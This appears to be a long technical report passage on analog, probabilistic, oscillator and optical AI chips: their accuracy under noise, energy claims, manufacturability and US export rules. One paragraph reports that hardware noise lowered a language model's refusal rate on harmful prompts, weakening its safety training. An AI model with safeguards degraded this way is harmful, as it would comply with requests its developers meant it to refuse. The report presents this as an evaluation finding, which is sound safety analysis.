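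Programming a device is also inexact. The chip applies a pulse, measures the conductance and repeats until the conductance is close enough to the target, but some error remains. If the devices in the first column ended up at 10.5 and 31 instead of 10 and 30, the current would be 5.2 microamps, or 4% too high.

Conductances change after programming, especially in phase-change memory. aihwkit's *Inference and PCM Statistical Model*, part of the manual for IBM's analog simulator, describes a simple correction. Just after programming, the chip feeds the same input to every row and adds up the outputs, then repeats the test later. If the total has fallen from 6.5 to 5.85, digital circuits multiply all later outputs by 6.5/5.85, or about 1.11. Because every output is multiplied by the same factor, this cannot correct for some devices' conductance falling faster than others'.

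A crossbar multiplies changing inputs by stored weights, but attention multiplies two sets of numbers that both depend on the text, so the chip would have to write new values into the array for every token. Writing to the memories described above is too slow and uses too much energy for this, and it eventually wears them out. Most designs therefore run attention on digital circuits.

### IBM's language models under simulated noise

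*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) tests how these errors would affect two published language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (more than 3 billion weights) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion). The 64-core phase-change IBM chip that *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* introduces holds only about 4 million weights, so the team ran the models on GPUs and used a noise model of the chip to add random programming errors to their weights.

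Noise alone reduced Phi-3-mini's average score on nine tests from 70.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's from 45.5% to 35.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Phi-3-mini fell from 79.9% to 58.5%, and that score varied by about eight points either way across ten random draws of the noise. Each draw represents programming the weights anew, so two chips loaded from the same file could differ noticeably in ability.

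The team then trained both models to tolerate noise:

1. The original model wrote 20 billion tokens of text.
2. A copy learned to imitate the original on this text, while the software added random errors to the copy's weights. The best size for these errors was about 2% to 3% of the largest weight feeding the same output.
3. After each adjustment, the software trimmed unusually large weights. This let the remaining weights use more of each device's range, where the noise matters less.

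After this training, Phi-3-mini averaged 66.2% with noise, 3.8 points below the original model, and Llama averaged 40.9%, 4.6 points below its original. These scores also include the effect of 8-bit converters, but attention remained digital, at 16 bits. When the team rounded the noise-trained Phi-3-mini to 4-bit weights for digital chips, it averaged 66.6%, so the simulated analog version was about as accurate as the 4-bit digital one.

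Noise can also weaken the effects of safety training. The unmodified Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful prompts without noise and about 73% with it, though the result with noise varied by nearly seven points between draws. The noise-trained version refused about 81% with or without noise. A safety test of the digital model would therefore not be enough to approve an analog copy that lacked noise training.

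For Phi-3-mini, the training took about 230 hours on 96 older Nvidia GPUs, or 22,000 GPU-hours. Keeping most of the model unchanged and training only a small set of added weights might take less compute. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 76.2% on a common-sense test under simulated phase-change noise, compared with 78.9% in digital form.

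In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) avoided retraining by rearranging the calculation. Suppose four columns would output 8, 0, 0 and 0, so the converter's range has to reach 8. Their method mixes the weights before storing them, so that the columns output four values of size 4 instead, and digital circuits undo the mixing afterwards. The converter then needs only half the range, so its steps can be half as large. The mixing also spreads out unusually large weights.

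In a simulation of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after the memory was programmed, Microsoft's 14-billion-weight model Phi-4 scored 27.0% without the method and 72.2% with it. It scored 74.4% in ordinary digital form. If this result holds on real chips, anyone with suitable hardware could move a published model onto it without a GPU cluster.

Tolerance for analog weight errors may also depend on the type of model. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds, lose accuracy more gradually under these errors than models that write one token at a time.

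Far smaller models have run on real devices. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* describes a language model with 7.1 million distinct weights, while Phi-4 has about 2,000 times as many. IBM stored the smaller model's weights in 28.3 million phase-change devices and reused them across 12 layers. The model classifies text rather than writing it, and its average accuracy on seven tasks was 1.8% below the digital version's.

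### Attention on capacitors

*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for an analog attention circuit. The circuit stores values as charge on tiny capacitors, which it can rewrite in about 15 nanoseconds. One set of arrays compares the new token with the last 1,024 tokens, and a second set combines the information from those that match. The signal between the two sets stays analog, which avoids one round of conversion.

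The team simulated the circuit using TSMC's design data for a 28-nanometre process, but did not build a chip. It also adapted GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, to work within the circuit's limits, such as having only eight levels for each stored value. The adapted model scored within about a point of the original on five multiple-choice tests. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, it scored 27.9%, compared with 32.6% for the original.

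Leroux and colleagues calculated that attention would run 300 times as fast as on an Nvidia RTX 4090 and use 1/90,000 as much energy. The workload was too small to keep the card busy. One layer's attention takes about 3 million operations per token, which the RTX 4090 could do in about 30 nanoseconds at its peak rate. By the paper's figures, the card took about 20 microseconds, so its arithmetic circuits were idle more than 99% of the time. A GPU serving many users at once would compare much better.

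The figures also leave out the rest of the model. If attention accounted for a third of a model's energy use, reducing attention's share to zero would save only that third.

Leakage could also be a problem, because the simulated capacitors lose most of their charge in 5 milliseconds. The team assumed the whole model would produce a token in under a microsecond, but at one token per millisecond, the speed NorthPole reached, stored values would fade by 18% with each new token. The team points out that newer transistors can hold charge about 1,000 times as long, which would reduce the loss to 0.02%.

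### IBM and Micron's flash-memory chip

The most promising hardware result of 2026 for large models comes from IBM and the memory maker Micron. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a 14-nanometre logic chip to a wafer of 3D NAND flash, which stacks memory cells in many layers. The prototype holds 24 million weights, or 4.8 million per square millimetre, compared with 66,000 for an earlier IBM phase-change chip.

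Each weight uses four flash cells, and the team programs two of them to one of 16 conductances. The measured errors were equivalent to using weights of between three and four bits. The team stored an image classifier with 11 million weights on the chip. The chip did all the multiplications with those weights, and ordinary software did the rest. The classifier got 96.0% of images right on a test with ten categories, compared with 96.4% in software. On a harder test with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 79.8% in software to 76.6% with the chip.

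Converters and other support circuits take up about 5 square millimetres, while the flash cells take up only 0.25. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink the support circuits considerably, since the prototype includes extra ones for testing.

The chip performed up to 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt. An H100 peaks at 1.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt when its share of the server's power is counted, so the analog chip is 2.6 times as efficient. Büchel and colleagues cite a projection that analog chips could be up to 1,000 times as efficient as GPUs on some language models.

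Much of the difference in efficiency depends on how busy the GPU is. In IBM's NorthPole test, an H100 serving one user performed only about 3.5 billion operations a second per watt, because it spent most of its time waiting for weights. The flash chip's peak of 4.2 trillion is 1,200 times that, but it covers only the arrays and their converters. A complete system would also need power for attention and for links between chips. Like NorthPole, an analog machine would have its largest advantage when serving few users.

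### Peking University's equation solver

*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a different problem, finding the unknown vector x in Ax = b when the matrix A and vector b are known. A crossbar with feedback circuits can produce only a rough answer in one step, so the team corrected a rough answer repeatedly.

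The same idea works with single numbers. Suppose the equation is 1.1x = 1, and the rough solver treats 1.1 as 1.

1. The rough solver gives x = 1. An accurate multiplication gives 1.1 × 1 = 1.1, which is 0.1 too high.
2. The rough solver turns this error into a correction of −0.1, so x = 0.9. Now 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is 0.01 too low.
3. The next correction gives x = 0.91, and the one after that gives 0.909. The exact answer is 0.90909…

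The Peking system gained about three bits of precision per cycle, or about one decimal digit, even though the solver itself never became more accurate. It reached 24-bit precision, comparable to standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, after nine cycles for a 4×4 matrix and ten for a 16×16 matrix, which the team divided into blocks.

The precision comes from doing many low-precision multiplications. The devices store only three bits each, so the team split each number into slices, multiplied the slices separately and combined the results digitally. Solving one 4×4 equation with 12-bit numbers took 288 analog matrix multiplications over three cycles.

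The system was a laboratory setup controlled by a personal computer. The rough solver was an 8×8 array on a circuit board, and a separate chip with a million memory cells did the accurate multiplications. As a practical test, the team used the system to separate the signals of several phones at a base station with many antennas. After three cycles, it made no more errors than a 32-bit digital processor.

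### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Zuo and colleagues measured how long the analog circuits took to settle, about 120 nanoseconds for the rough solver and 60 for a multiplication, and used these times to project the performance of larger arrays. They then counted how many operations a digital processor would need for the same equation and divided that number by the projected time. They did not time their system against a complete GPU.

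The number of operations a digital processor would need rises with the cube of the matrix size, while the time for one analog step hardly changes, so the analog system's calculated speed grows very quickly as matrices get larger. For 128×128 matrices, solved in blocks on 32×32 arrays, its projected speed was about ten times that of the digital processors, and its projected energy efficiency was three to five times theirs. The largest rough solver the team had built was 8×8.

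The best case also assumes an array large enough to handle the whole 128×128 matrix, which would improve speed roughly another ten times, and faster circuits, which would add a further factor of four. Multiplying these rounded figures by the earlier gain gives a speedup of about 400 times, while the paper describes the best case as up to three orders of magnitude.

The comparison also used only one core of each GPU. An H100 has more than 14,000 of the small arithmetic units that Nvidia calls cores, so 1,000 times the speed of one core is less than a fourteenth of the whole chip's speed. The team scaled its figures to a single core because a GPU's speed rises in proportion to its number of cores. It says each core has only a few million transistors, as does the specialized digital chip it also considered. The factor of 1,000 therefore compares the analog chip with small circuits, and doesn't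 mean that one analog chip would replace 1,000 GPUs.

Even if the projection were right, the solver would have limited use for language models, because running a model mostly involves multiplying by matrices rather than solving equations with them. Some training methods do solve such equations, and Zuo and colleagues mention this as a possible use but did not test it.

### The chip said to be 478 times faster than an A100

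In July 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* reported another result from Peking University, this time with the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Chik, 2026). The chip reconstructs the surface of the human cortex for uses such as guiding surgeons. The task is to bend a smooth closed surface, step by step, until it follows the brain's folds without tearing or crossing itself. A small neural network, trained in advance, determines how the surface moves.

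The software that does this must also set the length of each step. Steps that are too long cause errors and steps that are too short waste time, so a conventional computer may try several lengths before it finds a suitable one. The new chip avoids this search by using drift. Its designers control how the conductance of some phase-change devices fades, and the fading sets the step length. Other devices on the chip store the network's weights.

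Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) says the team made the chip on a 40-nanometre process, with memory arrays covering 0.28 square millimetres. The "speed of human brain" in the title refers to response time. One round of calculation takes 2.12 milliseconds, while signals in the cortex take tens of milliseconds.

*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) reports that the chip was 3.8 to 36 times as fast as earlier specialized hardware and 50 to 478 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, which launched in 2020. The comparison with the A100 used both hardware measurements and simulations.

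Storing weights in the circuits that do the arithmetic can explain only part of this speedup. Zheng and Valov (2026), in *利用物理特性实现存内计算*, a commentary first published in *Science*, attribute about a quarter of the delay on a conventional computer to moving weights. Eliminating that quarter would make the task only a third faster. The rest of the speedup must come from other changes, such as the method of choosing steps and circuits built for this one calculation. A language model has no such steps to choose, so these results are weak evidence of how fast the design would run one.

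Zheng and Valov also ask whether the controlled drift would stay reliable over a wider temperature range and how much error would build up over long use.

### What a trillion weights would take

Narayanan and colleagues list the density of several analog chips. Dividing a trillion weights by each density gives the area of silicon required. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,000 square millimetres.

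| Chip | Logic process | Memory | Weights on the chip | Wafers for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | 14 nanometres | 3D NAND flash | 24 million | 3 |
| Video-analysis chip, 2022 | 40 nanometres | NOR flash | 76 million | 35 |
| IBM speech-recognition chip, 2023 | 14 nanometres | Phase-change | 8.5 million | 210 |
| University of Michigan chip, 2025 | 65 nanometres | Resistive | 64,000 | 3,600 |

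These figures assume that every part of every wafer works. The IBM and Micron design would also need flash wafers bonded to its three logic wafers. Even so, it would take far less silicon than the 40 wafers that the simplest NorthPole version would need for a trillion 4-bit weights. Seven H100s could hold the same model with about a thirty-fifth as much logic silicon as the IBM and Micron design, though they would also need high-bandwidth memory.

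Storing a trillion weights would take about 42,000 copies of the flash prototype, with 4 trillion memory cells and 85 million output converters in total. If all the copies ran at once, they would draw about 29 kilowatts and perform as many operations per second as 60 H100s at their peak. Each array can use only one layer of its cells at a time, so adding layers lets it hold a larger model but doesn't make it faster.

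The system would also need digital processors to handle attention and ordinary memory to hold the users' conversations. These parts might not have to be leading-edge, but they would use space and power that the estimate excludes.

Some faults would be tolerable, because a neural network can work with slightly wrong weights. A failed converter would matter more than a failed cell, because each converter in the flash chip serves 512 weights in each of 48 layers, or about 25,000 in total. If one in 1,000 converters failed, about 0.2% of the model's weights, or 2 billion, would be affected. A manufacturer could discard the worst chips or include spare columns.

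Small tests cannot establish how often memory cells fail. Zuo and colleagues programmed 400 resistive cells, and all of them worked. But if 0.7% of cells were faulty, a test of that size would have about a 6% chance of finding none. At that rate, 4 trillion cells would include 28 billion faulty ones.

Loading a model could also be slow, because the team programs the flash cells one at a time. If each took a millisecond, filling one chip would take about 13 hours, although engineers could fill many chips at once. The delay would matter little for a model that stayed the same for months, but it would seriously hinder training.

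### Who could make these chips

None of these chips needs EUV lithography. Both Peking University chips use mature 40-nanometre processes, and Zuo and colleagues had theirs made on a commercial production line. They say the resistive memory fits into standard manufacturing and needs no rare materials. In Europe, *High Precision Close to Analog Programming of PCM Cells* tested an analog circuit on a 28-nanometre phase-change process from STMicroelectronics.

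Producing an analog AI chip at large scale would take more than a commercial process. Ordinary memory only has to distinguish a few states reliably, but an analog array depends on the exact current from each cell and needs thousands of accurate converters. The factory would have to control both across whole wafers.

Flash memory is the strongest candidate for mass production, because several companies, including China's YMTC, already make 3D NAND in enormous quantities. YMTC also bonds memory wafers to logic wafers in its commercial products, and China's older lithography machines can easily make the 14-nanometre logic. But the prototype used a custom flash wafer from Micron, and Narayanan and colleagues attached individual logic chips to it as a proof of concept. For volume production, they would still have to match whole logic wafers to flash wafers.

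If someone solved these problems, export controls on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory would not prevent people from making chips that could run a very large model. This possibility is more serious than the one NorthPole raises, because these chips would need much less silicon. It is uncertain because nobody has run a model with even a billion weights on such a chip. Whether the export rules would cover the finished chips is a separate question.

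### Training on analog arrays

Büchel and colleagues call analog in-memory computing "rather unsuitable for training". One reason is that training makes small changes to weights, while analog devices can only change in fairly coarse steps. If a device has 16 levels between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.13. A hundred changes of 0.001 would leave the device where it was if the chip rounded each one separately.

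The chip could add up small changes in digital memory and adjust the device once they totaled a full step. But it would then have to store a digital number for every weight it trained, which removes much of the benefit of analog storage. Noise also affects backpropagation, and many devices respond differently to pulses that raise their conductance than to pulses that lower it.

In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) reduce the problem by training only a small part of the model. Their method leaves the original weights fixed and, for each large matrix, trains two narrow ones whose product is added to it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the original matrix has 16.8 million weights. Two matrices with an inner width of 16 have about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. The method saves up small updates to the narrow matrices before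 writing them to the devices.

This improved training under noisy conditions for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. No analog chip in the table above could hold either model, so the result depends on simulated hardware. *ECRAM Switching-Curve-Aware Analog Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models* uses measurements from real electrochemical memory devices, but it also simulates the training of its model, which has 70 million weights.

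Both projects begin with a model already trained digitally. They could eventually let a machine adapt to its user or surroundings, but they don't replace the original training run. For now, the developer of a large analog model would still need GPUs or similar chips to train it, and would have an exact digital copy of the weights before loading them onto the analog devices, even if no one could read them back later.

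## Extropic, Unconventional AI and light-based chips

A crossbar uses physics for one operation, multiplying a matrix by a vector, and leaves the rest to digital circuits. Some companies want to use physics for more of the computation. They let a group of connected circuits or a beam of light evolve on its own, then read the answer from its final state.

The American start-ups Extropic and Unconventional AI published models for such machines in 2026. Extropic claims more than 100 times a GPU's energy efficiency, and Unconventional AI is aiming for 1,000 times. Neither company has reported running its model on the hardware it was designed for. In the designs with detailed energy estimates, the supporting circuits would use almost all the energy.

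### How Extropic's random bits work

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduces Z1, a chip with 269,568 probabilistic bits, or "pbits". Each pbit runs ordinary transistors at such a low voltage that their thermal noise can flip its output between +1 and −1. It connects to 16 neighbors, which push it towards one value or the other, and the user sets the strength of these connections.

The settings give every possible pattern of pbits an energy:

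E(s) = −(Σ b_i × s_i + Σ J_ij × s_i × s_j)

Here s_i is the value of pbit i, b_i is its own bias, and J_ij is the strength of the connection between pbits i and j. The chip produces each pattern with the probability given by the Boltzmann formula:

P(s) = e^(−E(s)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all patterns, so the probabilities add up to 1. Patterns with lower energy are more likely.

Suppose two pbits have no bias and a connection of 0.5 between them. The energy is −0.5 if they have the same value and 0.5 if they differ. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65 and e^−0.5 is about 0.61, Z is about 4.51. Each of the two matching patterns has a probability of 36.6%, and each of the other two has a probability of 13.4%. The pbits therefore agree 73% of the time.

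Calculating Z directly for the whole chip would mean adding up 2^269,568 terms. Z1 avoids this by updating each pbit based on the current values of its neighbors. In the example, if one pbit is +1, the other has a 73% chance of becoming +1. The chip updates unconnected pbits together, producing more than 50 million samples a second, and eventually produces each pattern with the right frequency. Ordinary computers can run the same method, known as Gibbs sampling, but Extropic expects Z1 to use far less energy.

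### From random bits to a language model

Language models calculate with lists of numbers, so Extropic averages many samples to get each number. If one pbit in the example stays at +1, the other averages 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, which is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of 0.5. With more neighbors, the average is tanh(bias + weighted sum of the neighbors' values). Many neural networks use units that do the same calculation.

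The average is approximate. Extropic's speed estimate assumes 32 samples, which would give a typical error of 0.16 in this example. Halving the error would take four times as many samples.

Each input needs several pbits. Extropic uses four, weighted 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so the values +1, +1, −1 and +1 represent about 0.34. Since a pbit has 16 connections, it can receive only four inputs, while a unit in an ordinary language model may receive thousands.

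Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) describes language models designed around this limit. Each unit in the layers meant for Z1 has four inputs and 4-bit weights. The models use running totals over earlier tokens instead of ordinary attention. A companion field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a digital chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, does the calculations that don't suit Z1. It also handles the readout, which scores every token in the vocabulary so that the system can choose the next one.

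To find out how much sparse connections worsen performance, Extropic trained models similar to GPT-2 on web text. Each unit had 4, 16, 32, 64 or 128 inputs, or was fully connected. At every level of connectivity, the models predicted text better as Extropic increased the training computation, following a trend similar to that of ordinary language models. But the fully connected models seemed to make better use of each operation.

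The largest of these runs used about 10^18 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 500 million times as much. The trend is therefore weak evidence about whether sparse models would keep improving at the scale of frontier AI. In separate tests, Extropic trained models with the Z1T design but did not round their activations to fit the pbits.

Extropic also released one model, Z1T-0. mlx-community's *Z1T-0 (MLX)*, a version that outside developers converted for Apple computers, lists 1.24 billion weights. Almost all of these are in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, which Z1 would not process. The rest of the model has only four layers, and the developers describe the model's output as "short and repetitive".

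### Where the factor of 139 comes from

Extropic's energy figures are projections based on its best estimate of Z1's energy per sample, which comes from experiments with similar pbits on an earlier test chip, X0. For a small four-layer model, Extropic estimates that a Z1 system would use 0.29 microjoules per token. An H100 running at 10% of its peak rate would use 40.9 microjoules, or 139 times as much. At its full rate, it would use 14 times as much.

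The comparison assumes that the H100 multiplies by all the zeros in the sparse model. In a layer with 512 inputs, each unit uses only four, so more than 99% of the multiplications are unnecessary. GPUs are bad at skipping scattered zeros, but nobody would choose this model for a GPU. In a fairer comparison, the H100 would run a smaller, fully connected model that predicts text equally well.

Z1 accounts for only 3% of the projected energy, and the FPGA uses the rest. If the FPGA did the sparse multiplications too, they would take about 0.04 microjoules at the 0.2 picojoules per operation that Extropic assumes, while Z1 would use 0.009. The tanh calculations would add to the FPGA's figure, but the total would still be far below the H100's. Most of the projected saving therefore comes from leaving out weights, and a digital chip could get much of it without random bits.

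The 0.29 microjoules also exclude the readout and the movement of data between Z1 and the FPGA. With the readout on the FPGA, Extropic's estimate rises to 136.4 microjoules. The H100's total would rise too. If the small model uses the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens as Z1T-0, the figures would be:

| What the estimate includes | Z1 and FPGA | H100 at 10% of peak | H100 at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
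| Everything except the readout | 0.29 microjoules | 40.9 microjoules | 4.1 microjoules |
| Readout as well | 136.4 microjoules | 132 microjoules | 13.2 microjoules |

On these assumptions, the advantage disappears for the complete model. Extropic could move the readout to a GPU or another accelerator, but if an H100 did the readout for both systems at 10% of its peak, Z1T would use only about 30% less energy. The readout matters less in large models, where the other layers do most of the computation.

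Extropic estimates that its system would take 58.8 microseconds per token for one user, compared with 102 for the H100 it tested. It also assumes that the FPGA draws 1.5 watts even when idle. Over 58.8 microseconds, that comes to 88 microjoules, about 300 times the 0.29 microjoules in the headline comparison. To reach the lower figure, the FPGA would have to share its power among hundreds of tokens at once or switch off almost completely between steps.

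As in IBM's headline comparison for NorthPole, the H100 served only one user. The model used only 0.006% of the H100's arithmetic capacity, and Extropic acknowledges that the H100 would do much better with many users. To test the claim properly, Extropic would need to measure a complete Z1 system against a digital chip of suitable size.

### Who could make Z1, and how many chips it would take

Extropic has finished designing Z1 and sent it for manufacture. *Thermodynamic Hardware* still lists the products that contain it as available for early access in 2027. The company has not named the factory or the manufacturing process, but Extropic (2026) says its chips can use mature nodes and that two factories have already made versions of X0. The company plans to have a successor, Z1.5, made in the United States. The US Department of Commerce has signed a nonbinding letter of intent to provide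 up to $75 million.

Z1 would not depend on EUV, since mature nodes don't use it. The chip also keeps its settings beside the pbits. But a large model would need an enormous number of chips. Extropic lists 2.1 million connections for Z1, and each weight needs four, one for each pbit of the input, so one chip could hold about 530,000 weights. A trillion weights would take 1.9 million chips and up to 1.9 megawatts, not counting the FPGAs. If the chips were close to their maximum size of 12 millimetres per side, they would fill about 3,900 wafers, compared with 40 in the simplest estimate for NorthPole.

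Even these numbers may be too low. One of Extropic's diagrams lists only 215,904 adjustable connection settings, a tenth of the number given elsewhere. This may be a misprint, but if it is correct, a chip could not set every connection separately.

Extropic plans to build a cluster of a billion pbits in 2027. It would need about 3,700 chips and hold about two billion weights. Independent work suggests that connecting the chips is feasible. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine that spreads its pbits over several chips. The machine matched a GPU's results as long as the chips exchanged information quickly enough, and its results worsened gradually when they did not.

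Other companies are pursuing similar ideas. Normal Computing, for example, has sent its own physics-based chip for manufacture and claims it is up to 1,000 times as energy-efficient on selected tasks.

### Unconventional AI's image generator

Unconventional AI uses oscillators, circuits that repeat a cycle like a metronome. An oscillator's phase is its position in that cycle. When two oscillators are connected, each can speed up or slow down the other. The company represents them with the Kuramoto model:

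dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ K_ij × sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the phase of oscillator i, ω_i is its natural speed, and K_ij is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. Suppose one oscillator's natural speed is 1 radian per second higher than another's, and each pulls on the other with a strength of 1. They will settle into the same rhythm, with the naturally faster one 30 degrees ahead. At that angle, the pulls slow the faster one by 0.5 radians per second and speed up the other by the same amount, so their speeds match. Thousands of oscillators can form much more complicated patterns.

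Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) uses these patterns to generate images. 新浪科技's *第一个用物理做计算原语的大规模生成模型Un-0来了，或将AI能耗降低1000倍？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the announcement, describes the process:

1. The software gives every oscillator a random phase.
2. A smaller group of oscillators represents the chosen category, such as "volcano", and pulls on the main group.
3. The oscillators influence one another for a fixed time.
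4. The software records their phases.
5. A small conventional neural network, the decoder, turns the phases into pixels.

During training, the team adjusted the strength of the connections, the oscillators' natural speeds and the decoder's weights. A separate image-recognition network extracted features from generated and real images, and the training method moved the generated images' features towards those of the real ones. It did not prescribe how the oscillators should behave while generating an image. The largest version has 16,384 oscillators and 322 million parameters, less than 13% of them in the decoder. Training took about 80 hours on eight Nvidia B200s, or 640 GPU-hours.

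This version makes 64-by-64-pixel images and reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 6.74 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FID measures how much the features of generated images differ statistically from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. Un-0 matches or beats the original results of some well-known image generators from around 2018 to 2021, such as BigGAN, but trails later ones such as EDM.

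The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* compares the results of the model, Un-0, to those of Stable Diffusion. The comparison is too generous, since Stable Diffusion makes much larger images from written descriptions, while Un-0 makes images only from a list of categories. The article also notes that Unconventional AI has not built a chip. Un-0 runs as a simulation on ordinary hardware, and the company's factor of 1,000 is a goal. Krishnamoorthy's presentation for the company, *The next substrate for intelligence*, gives it five years to reach that goal.

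### An independent test of the idea

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, trained two similar systems at the University of Rochester and Rice University. One uses oscillators and the other uses "spins", voltages that settle between −1 and 1. They compared their FID scores with Un-0's on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten categories:

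| Number of oscillators or spins | Un-0 | Sun and colleagues' oscillators | Sun and colleagues' spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11.16 | 10.86 | 11.57 |
| 2,048 | 9.38 | 8.26 | 7.62 |
| 4,096 | 8.86 | 5.37 | 6.40 |

Sun and colleagues' design is also easier to build because it keeps all the connections fixed and changes only one bias for each oscillator or spin. Un-0 needs a different set of connections for each category, and rewriting connections on a physical chip takes time and may require recalibration.

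Sun and colleagues also tested how much the physical system contributes. Without the oscillators, the decoder received only random numbers and a signal for the category, and the average FID worsened from 5.41 to 10.14. With oscillators whose connections stayed random, it was 10.02, so training the connections made a large difference. But the decoder alone came close to the 8.86 of Un-0's version with 4,096 oscillators, although the two teams trained their systems differently. Good scores on small images are therefore weak evidence that oscillators could replace most of a large neural network.

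The team then designed a circuit for the spins and simulated a version on a mature 65-nanometre process, with only 64 spins, that generated handwritten digits. From this, Sun and colleagues projected that 4,096 spins would use 0.11 microjoules per image. Even on an efficient analog chip, the decoder would raise the total to 5.9 microjoules and account for 98% of it. With the decoder on a GPU, each image would take millijoules. As with Z1T, making the physical part more efficient would hardly reduce the total.

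The physical part can tolerate imprecise components. When Sun and colleagues trained the models with weights of only four or five bits and random errors of up to 5%, the FID rose by less than 0.5. They have not yet tested this on a manufactured chip.

### The problem of connecting every oscillator

Un-0's parameter count implies that every oscillator in the main group can pull on every other. The group's 16,384 oscillators would have about 268 million connections, and doubling the number of oscillators would quadruple the number of connections. Each connection takes up space on a chip and uses power.

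Sara Achour, a co-founder of Unconventional AI according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, has worked at Stanford on how a chip's area and power grow with the number and precision of its connections. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), which she co-wrote, concludes that a practical design needs sparse connections and weights with few bits. Its design arranges oscillators in a grid, connects only nearby ones, and uses 4-bit weights.

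They estimate that this design would use 23 microjoules per image, about a hundredth of what digital methods need. It reached an FID of 27.6 on handwritten digits and 80.8 on small pictures of clothing. These scores are three to four times better than earlier analog designs that engineers could build, but they are poor for such simple images. Unconventional AI has not yet shown that Un-0 would keep its quality with the sparse connections Wang recommends.

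A physical version of Un-0 would probably not need a leading-edge factory, since Sun and colleagues' circuit works in simulation at 65 nanometres. But both teams trained their models on conventional hardware. If Unconventional AI builds its chip, it plans to sell access over a network, so customers would not have to own one. It is also unclear whether researchers could follow what thousands of oscillators compute.

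### Computing with light

Light can multiply numbers as it passes through a material, and many beams can do so at once. In 2025, the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a processor that ran conventional neural networks, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 peaks at about 1.4 trillion per watt, counting only the card's power. Microsoft's analog optical computer, also published in *Nature* that year, passes signals repeatedly between light and analog electronics until they settle. Microsoft used it to classify small images and help reconstruct a medical scan, but the prototype handled only 256 weights at a time. Microsoft estimates that a much larger future machine of this design could be more than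 100 times as efficient as a GPU.

UCLA Samueli's *Sustainable Generative AI* describes a system that also uses light, in this case to generate images. A small digital network turns random noise into a pattern, a laser shines through the pattern, and a fixed optical device shapes the light into a picture. The system has produced images in the style of Van Gogh. The light passes through once, while the digital model that CNSI at UCLA compares it with takes 1,000 steps. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of using light, because some digital generators also need only one step, including several that Sun and colleagues tested. The optical system still needs a digital processor for each image, and its developers train the digital and optical parts together before using it.

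## The US chip export rule and the older controls on neural computers

The United States controls AI chip exports mainly through entry 3A090 of its Commerce Control List. The entry sets performance thresholds, and a company needs a license to send China any chip that reaches them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first published the entry in October 2022, and that version named analog, spiking and light-based hardware. A year later the bureau rewrote the entry to cover chips with "digital processing units".

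None of the brain-inspired or analog chips described so far clearly reaches the current thresholds, although NorthPole comes closer than its modest arithmetic speed might suggest. CSIS was therefore largely right to call US export controls on neuromorphic computing weak. But a much older entry in those controls covers "neural computers" of any speed, and Loihi 2 may fit it.

### What the 2022 text covered

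The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) controlled exports of chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting working memory, and that also had a processing score of at least 4,800. A digital chip's score was its operations per second, in trillions, times the length of the numbers in bits. For example, a chip that did 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scored exactly 4,800.

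The rule had a separate paragraph for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units. An analog signal has no length in bits, so the rule multiplied the number of operations by 8, whatever the unit's real precision. IBM and Micron's flash chip would have scored as an 8-bit chip, even though its errors are equivalent to those from using three- to four-bit weights. If a chip had both digital and analog units, the exporter added their scores together.

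The bureau used the term "primitive computational unit" for any device that takes inputs, may hold adjustable weights, and produces outputs. Its examples included artificial neurons, spiking units, photonics and memristors (including resistive and phase-change memory cells). These examples therefore covered the basic parts of Loihi 2, the analog memory chips and Lightmatter's optical processor.

Under the rule, each update of a unit's output counted as 2N − 1 operations, where N was the number of inputs plus the number of adjustable weights. If a crossbar column with 512 input wires and 512 stored weights is one unit, N is 1,024 and each output counts as 2,047 operations. An engineer would normally count 512 multiplications and 511 additions, or 1,023 operations. If each device in the column is a separate unit, it has one input and one weight, so it counts as three operations and the whole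 column counts as 1,536. Read literally, the rule could give the same hardware different scores depending on what its maker called a unit.

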